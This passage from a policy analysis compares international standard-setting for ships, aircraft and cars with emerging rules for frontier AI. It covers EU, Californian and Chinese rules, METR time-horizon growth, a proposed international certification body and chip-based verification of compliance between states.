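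California's law applies above 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is covered in the EU but not in California. Signatories to the EU code must report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas under California's law the theft itself must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that California's choices in applying the law will matter well beyond the state.

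OpenAI said in September that it was also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Digital Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Its reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). OpenAI also supports Appia, an industry effort to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. Neither effort has yet produced a standard that a government requires.

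### China's national standards

Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services for the public that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote the technical requirements in 2024, and a recommended national standard followed in 2025.

The 2024 text sets a pass mark, which frontier standards elsewhere mostly lack. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. But the questions mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be able to write software for an attack on a power grid.

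In September 2025 TC260 also issued a governance framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework is guidance and sets no thresholds. China's binding rules apply to its frontier models before launch, as the American framework does, but the two governments therefore mainly check for different dangers.

### Government institutes and the United Nations

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does the work closest to a common test. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (British AI Security Institute, 2026). China is not a member. The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share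 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), on choosing and running tests that a computer can score. The document is not binding and sets no threshold. It deals with problems like the number of attempts in the hacking example. It is less useful for measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, which requires experiments with people.

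Members also have national aims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted that the network's early consensus reflected many of the institute's own centre's efforts, and promised to keep advocating for American interests there (NIST, 2026). The centre has since changed its name to fit President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

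Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release for three years, but it cannot force a company to hand one over. It depends on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In October the institute announced work on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not seek to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, AI Security Institute, 2026).

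The United Nations does not write technical standards for frontier AI. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which reports on the evidence but does not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Chatham House argued that the dialogue could not establish minimum global rules without the United States, which prefers agreements with chosen partners. In September, 21 governments and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

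| Who writes it | Main output | Legal force | Does it reach frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 on management (2023) | None, unless a law or contract refers to it | Only through the developer's management |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for high-risk systems, overdue | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | Only through products built on them |
| Experts appointed by the EU | Code of practice (2025) | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes |
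| US federal agencies | Unpublished testing framework (2026) | Voluntary, but the government has used export controls | Yes, if closed and strong at hacking |
| California, New York and Illinois | Laws on safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding on large developers | Yes |
| China's TC260 | Security requirements for public AI services (2024–25) | Recommended, alongside compulsory registration | Yes, mainly on content |
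| Institute network | Best practice on automated tests (2026) | None | Yes |
| ITU with ISO and IEC | Shared database and summits | None | No separate requirements |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific report and meetings | None | Only as a subject of study |

### Whose assessment counts abroad

No government is known to have agreed to accept another's assessment of a frontier model. The EU comes closest, because the AI Office acts for all 27 member states, so national authorities don't have to rely on one another's assessments. The AI Act also lets the EU recognise foreign testing bodies by agreement, but only for high-risk systems.

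Companies can use the same document in more than one jurisdiction, as OpenAI did when it wrote one framework to cover both California's law and the EU's rules on systemic risk. This saves OpenAI some work, but although Californian and European officials may read the same document, each would still decide separately whether it was good enough. With cars, by contrast, a Dutch certificate saves the German authority from repeating the tests.

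Other governments also depend on the United States for access to the models they might want to test. In early June Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the export directive cut it off within days. According to Chatham House, restrictions on foreign access also affected safety institutes outside the United States. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is still unknown whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a European or Japanese institute might have to rely on an American assessment without being able to read the test, the threshold or the result.

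## What the record predicts for frontier AI

The record on ships, aircraft, radio and cars supports five predictions about international standards for frontier AI. Voluntary texts will come before binding ones. Rules will require processes and evidence but set few numerical limits. A named human will stay responsible. The United States and China will accept a common form of rule without accepting each other's approvals. Countries will enforce the rules mainly by refusing market access. Five cases are too few to assign probabilities to these predictions, and frontier AI differs from the earlier machines in ways that weaken some of them.

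### How frontier AI differs

Ships have to enter ports and aircraft have to land, and officials can detain them when they do. A developer can sell a model's services abroad from a data centre at home, so inspectors abroad have nothing to detain. A government can still block the service or fine the company. But if a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, which means many more people could use a dangerous model than could build one.

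Ships have a flag and aircraft have a registration mark, but no international register lists AI models or the chips that run them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers using public sources and focusing on the largest sites had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them.

The leading developers are in very few countries. In 2022 private investors put $47.4 billion into AI in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. So fewer governments have to agree than in shipping, but an agreement could be nearly pointless if either the United States or China stayed out.

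Frontier AI's military value is also high. The shipping and aviation treaties largely exclude warships and military aircraft, which are separate machines from ferries and airliners, but the same AI model can serve a bank and an army's hackers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers only civilian rules. It explains that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample and governments often regulate those uses through unpublished documents. A civilian standard could therefore miss the uses that rival governments fear most.

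### Voluntary texts first, unless there is a disaster

The IMO issued voluntary guidelines for trials in 2019 and a voluntary code in 2026, and it does not expect a binding code before 2032. ICAO and WP.29 began with binding texts because existing treaties let them bind states. Frontier AI has no such treaty, so international rules for it would probably have to start as voluntary, as they did in shipping.

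The main reason to doubt this is that national and regional lawmakers have already acted. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, almost a year before the network of government AI institutes published its first advice on testing. A developer that wants European customers already faces binding rules. The prediction will probably hold for agreements between states, but it is a poor guide to what companies will have to do.

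A disaster might speed up international AI rules less than it did shipping rules. The port security code followed the September 2001 attacks within 15 months only because governments could add it to SOLAS, an existing treaty. For AI, they would first need a new treaty. Negotiating one can be quick, but the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about five weeks in late 1944, did not enter into force until 1947. National orders would almost certainly come first. In June 2026, the US government needed only one directive to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

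### Processes and safety cases, with few numerical limits

This is the most likely of the five predictions to hold, because most rules for frontier AI already fit it. Regulation 185, the MASS Code and ICAO's radio-link standards all leave the important figures to the company and the approving authority. The EU's code of practice lets AI developers set their own levels of acceptable risk. The EU and California use numbers only to decide which models the rules cover.

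The prediction could fail if rival governments tried to ban certain kinds of training. Each would want a limit it could check without trusting the other's judgement of a safety case. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a ban. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ training calculations, so even people who favour a ban disagree widely about where it should start.

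A limit of this kind also goes out of date quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To keep covering the same abilities, regulators would have to lower the limit at the same rate, and each reduction would bring many more developers under the rules.

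### The pace problem in numbers

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. ICAO left 32 months between adopting its rules for operators of remotely piloted aircraft and the date they were due to apply. At that rate of doubling, 32 months would hold

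32 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8.9 doublings, or growth by a factor of 2^8.9 ≈ 470

Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a rule adopted today with the same delay would first apply to models that could complete tasks of about 12,800 hours, which is more than six years of work for one full-time employee. From 2019 to 2025, however, the doubling time was about seven months, according to METR (2026). The table shows the growth at both rates.

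| Delay | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP.29: vote on Regulation 185 to entry into force | 7 | 4 times | 2 times |
| IMO: fastest SOLAS amendment, adoption to entry into force | 18 | 32 times | 6 times |
| ICAO: operator rules, adoption to original application date | 32 | 470 times | 24 times |
| ICAO: the same rules, if postponed to November 2030 | 80 | 4.9 million times | 2,800 times |

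The bottom row shows why nobody should read these figures as forecasts. Small errors in the doubling time also grow quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the method tested. But a change of 10% either way puts the 32-month factor anywhere between about 270 and 940.

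The horizons are less certain than the rate at which they are growing. As of January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from 5.3 to 66 hours.

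A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take a human 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

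Test results also may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap widened during 2026, so horizons may also be doubling more slowly in practice. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

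Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for a week on software may be no better at helping someone make a biological weapon, though longer horizons in programming are probably relevant to hacking.

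Even with these doubts, a rule that names a fixed test or a fixed list of dangerous abilities is likely to be out of date when it starts to apply. At the slower rate, time horizons would still grow 24-fold during ICAO's 32 months. A duty to test every new model with the best methods available at the time would be much less affected by the delay, so the pace of AI progress is another reason to expect rules about processes.

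Governments cannot simply remove the delay, because they need the time to pass laws and hire inspectors, which takes as long for a fast-moving technology as for a slow one. The best arrangement is probably a stable text that sets out duties, plus a separate list of tests that experts can change within weeks. None of the four UN bodies has a binding procedure that fast.

### A named person stays responsible

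Ships under the MASS Code still have a human master, and remotely piloted aircraft still have a pilot. A driverless car has no one in an equivalent role, so Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to set out who is responsible for what.

The car rules are the better guide to frontier AI. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each working for hours, and no operator could follow them all. Requiring someone to stand by for every copy, as the MASS Code does for every ship, would either remove most of the benefit or create what da Luz calls a capability gap, in which a person is responsible but unable to act. Rules on frontier AI are therefore more likely to assign responsibility to a company and its senior managers than to an operator on watch.

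Published weights are the main reason this could fail. Once strangers run copies of a model, the developer cannot correct or stop those copies, and whoever controls one may be anonymous. Regulators could still hold the developer responsible for the decision to publish.

### The United States, China and a common form

Both countries voted for the global version of the car rules, which has no mutual recognition. They have less in common on AI. Trager and colleagues argue that the great powers all want safe airliners and fewer nuclear-armed states, but that their interests diverge on AI. Some powers might use international inspections to learn what their rivals' best companies can do.

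A shared standard on hacking or weapons abilities is therefore less likely than the shared car rules were. The two countries could more easily agree on common terms, test methods and formats for reporting accidents, which disclose little and save both sides some work. The second half of the prediction, that there will be no mutual recognition, looks almost certain for the next few years, since even allies have not agreed to accept each other's assessments.

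### Enforcement through refused market access

Being refused access abroad pushed Thailand to rebuild its aviation regulator, and the same pressure can work on AI companies. The EU's AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the European market, which a company with customers there has good reason to avoid.

Refusing market access works much less well on published weights, because a company that gives its model away loses no sales when a country bans it. Refusal also harms the refusing country more than in aviation. Japan lost little by blocking new Thai flights, since passengers could use other airlines, but a country that refused the best American or Chinese models might have no equal substitute. The prediction therefore holds for paid online services, and becomes weaker the further ahead the refused developer is.

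### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for extending market access to AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. They borrow from ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF assesses whether countries have adopted its rules and whether the rules work, and it puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists.

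The scheme would work as follows:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on companies' expertise.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. A country that cannot afford one may ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own courts and officials still impose any penalties.
3. The IAIO checks that the law matches the standards and that the regulator can enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate.
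4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export AI chips to them.
5. To keep its certificate, a country must have those trade limits in its own law.

Governments could start with the first four steps, but the fifth changes the incentives most. Governments normally decide case by case whether to punish a violator, as they did with Thailand, and each would rather leave the punishing to others. If the limits were already in law, punishment would apply by default, and a government would have to act to avoid it. That would also make the agreement harder for governments to accept. If a large market left, others might follow, and the scheme would fall back to its weaker form or collapse.

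The paper sketches three national licences that the standards could require. The first is for training a model with more than about 10²⁴ calculations and releasing it. That threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. Companies that train such models would need the second, and would have to show that their security is good enough. The third is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to account for every chip they buy and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

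Suppose a company in an uncertified country publishes a cheap model, and a Portuguese company builds it into software for hospitals. If France is certified, it must keep that software off its market, so someone has to find out which model the software uses. The timber trade has a similar problem, because certified and uncertified planks look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with it by certifying every company that handles the wood between forest and shop. Trager and colleagues note that developers can mark digital files to show their origin. That helps with an honest supplier, but a dishonest one can copy a model, alter it and remove the mark far more easily than a timber merchant can disguise a shipment of wood.

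The plan deals better with trade secrets. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so international staff would not need to see a developer's methods. Countries would still have to share some knowledge, because nobody can set a sensible computing threshold without knowing how efficient the newest methods are. The paper's model for this sharing is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to use governments' intelligence, limiting access to a few staff who had signed confidentiality agreements. A country with leading developers could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though other governments would have less reason to follow it.

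The paper cites two trends as evidence that such schemes work. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, and airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a huge increase in passengers. The first trend is weak evidence because a country can adopt rules on money laundering without reducing it, as the paper partly concedes in a footnote. The second is weak because ICAO did not begin its safety audits until 1999, so the audits can't explain any earlier fall in accidents.

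Trager and colleagues count as a success the international effort that helped Kyrgyzstan fix a serious safety concern after a 2016 audit, but the EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines until June 2026. Governments that already run their own checks may keep them even when an international body is satisfied. The paper expects this, and suggests that countries with advanced AI could run separate assessments, as the American FAA does.

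Trade law is probably not an obstacle. The paper's appendix argues that world trade rules allow limits that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A scheme that mainly shut out one rival's models would be open to that accusation.

The greatest difficulty is that the scheme puts the most pressure on the countries that matter least to frontier AI. It might work well on a state that hosts large data centres and needs foreign chips. But the United States and China have large home markets and most of the leading developers, and a group of certified countries that excluded either would lose access to some of the best models. As a partial solution, the paper proposes reserving seats on the governing board for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for atomic energy, to give them a reason to join.

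Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months of the United Kingdom's global AI safety summit in November 2023. Three years later, no such organisation exists.

### Other kinds of international body

Ho and colleagues set out four kinds of institution, of which the certifying body is only one.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main obstacle |
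|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to a common view of risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Slow rule-making; getting countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Sharing useful AI without spreading dangerous AI |
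| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

The UN's scientific panel on AI resembles the commission, and the network of government institutes does a little of what the safety project would do. These two kinds of body require the least from governments, because neither has to decide whether a country has broken a rule. The panel has far less to draw on than its climate counterpart. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries used 14,000 papers to write a recent climate assessment.

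The paper anticipated the governance organisation's pace problem. It suggested working with faster expert bodies and letting a small group of countries deal with urgent risks first, but warned that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to recruit others later. The Collaborative could help with recruitment by rewarding members with access to its models, which might attract countries without leading developers more than a certificate would.

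### Checking whether countries comply

ICAO's auditors rely on access that governments grant, and nobody can run an international airline in secret. A country could hide the training of an AI model, so an agreement between rivals would need a way to detect it. Verification proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on chips because weights and algorithms are much easier to conceal.

Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unknown data centres, and finding the unknown data centres that already exist. They compared eight proposals and found much more attention to known data centres than to unknown ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, sets out six layers of checks, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeating part of a declared training run to see whether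 the result matches.

For now, it looks feasible for governments to track new chips from factory to data centre, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register every chip and its location with a central regulator. The paper also discusses shared export controls, but finds that they would be hard to maintain if a country later decided to leave the agreement.

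Finding hidden data centres is the weakest part. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

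A rough calculation shows what a site below that size could do. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in theory, and training might achieve a third of that. The time needed for a training run is then

days = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × ⅓ × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

A site with 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks, and one with 1,000 chips in about a year. The smaller site would take five weeks to reach the threshold of 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues suggested. The leading companies now use far more computing power, so a hidden site of that size could not keep up with them. But as methods improve, it could train models as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch.

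Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other, and what would happen to a country caught breaking the rules.

Outside checks on companies are difficult even when the company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but, to keep it from competitors, redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In aviation, by contrast, every ICAO member receives the technical details of a serious safety concern. An AI agreement would need similar disclosure, at least among governments, or each government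 would have to accept the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### Critics of the comparison with aviation

Some of the arguments against nuclear controls on AI also weaken the aviation model. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. It also argues that AI adds military value gradually, whereas a single bomb immediately changes a country's position. It recommends ICAO and the ITU as better models because they set common standards for things that almost everyone is allowed to have.

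But if AI has no scarce ingredient, certified countries would have little to withhold, and the export half of the Trager plan would fail. The commentary cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten reply in effect that the supply chain is likely to stay concentrated in the coming years. Both could be right, in which case export limits would work only temporarily, and governments would need to have the rest of the scheme running before the limits stopped working.

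The commentary also favors working through each industry's existing regulators. That suits AI built into a car or an aircraft, but it leaves out general-purpose models that can attack a power grid, because no industry's regulator examines them before release.

Another criticism is that the aviation regime is coping poorly with its own new technology. In *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?*, Hinata-Yamaguchi (2025) writes that governments have long treated civil aviation as a model of cooperation, but that drones and autonomous flight are now testing it. ICAO's 23 years of work on remotely piloted aircraft support this. Frontier AI has more in common with drones than with the ordinary airliners that earned the regime most of its good reputation. Those airliners changed slowly, belonged to companies that needed foreign airports, and crashed in public.

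*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups did much to make aviation and nuclear power safer, and that groups of AI developers could use their members' expertise in the same way. Such groups need no treaty, and AI companies have already formed some. But when airlines joined theirs, regulators could already revoke their licences, and most governments have no comparable power over AI developers.
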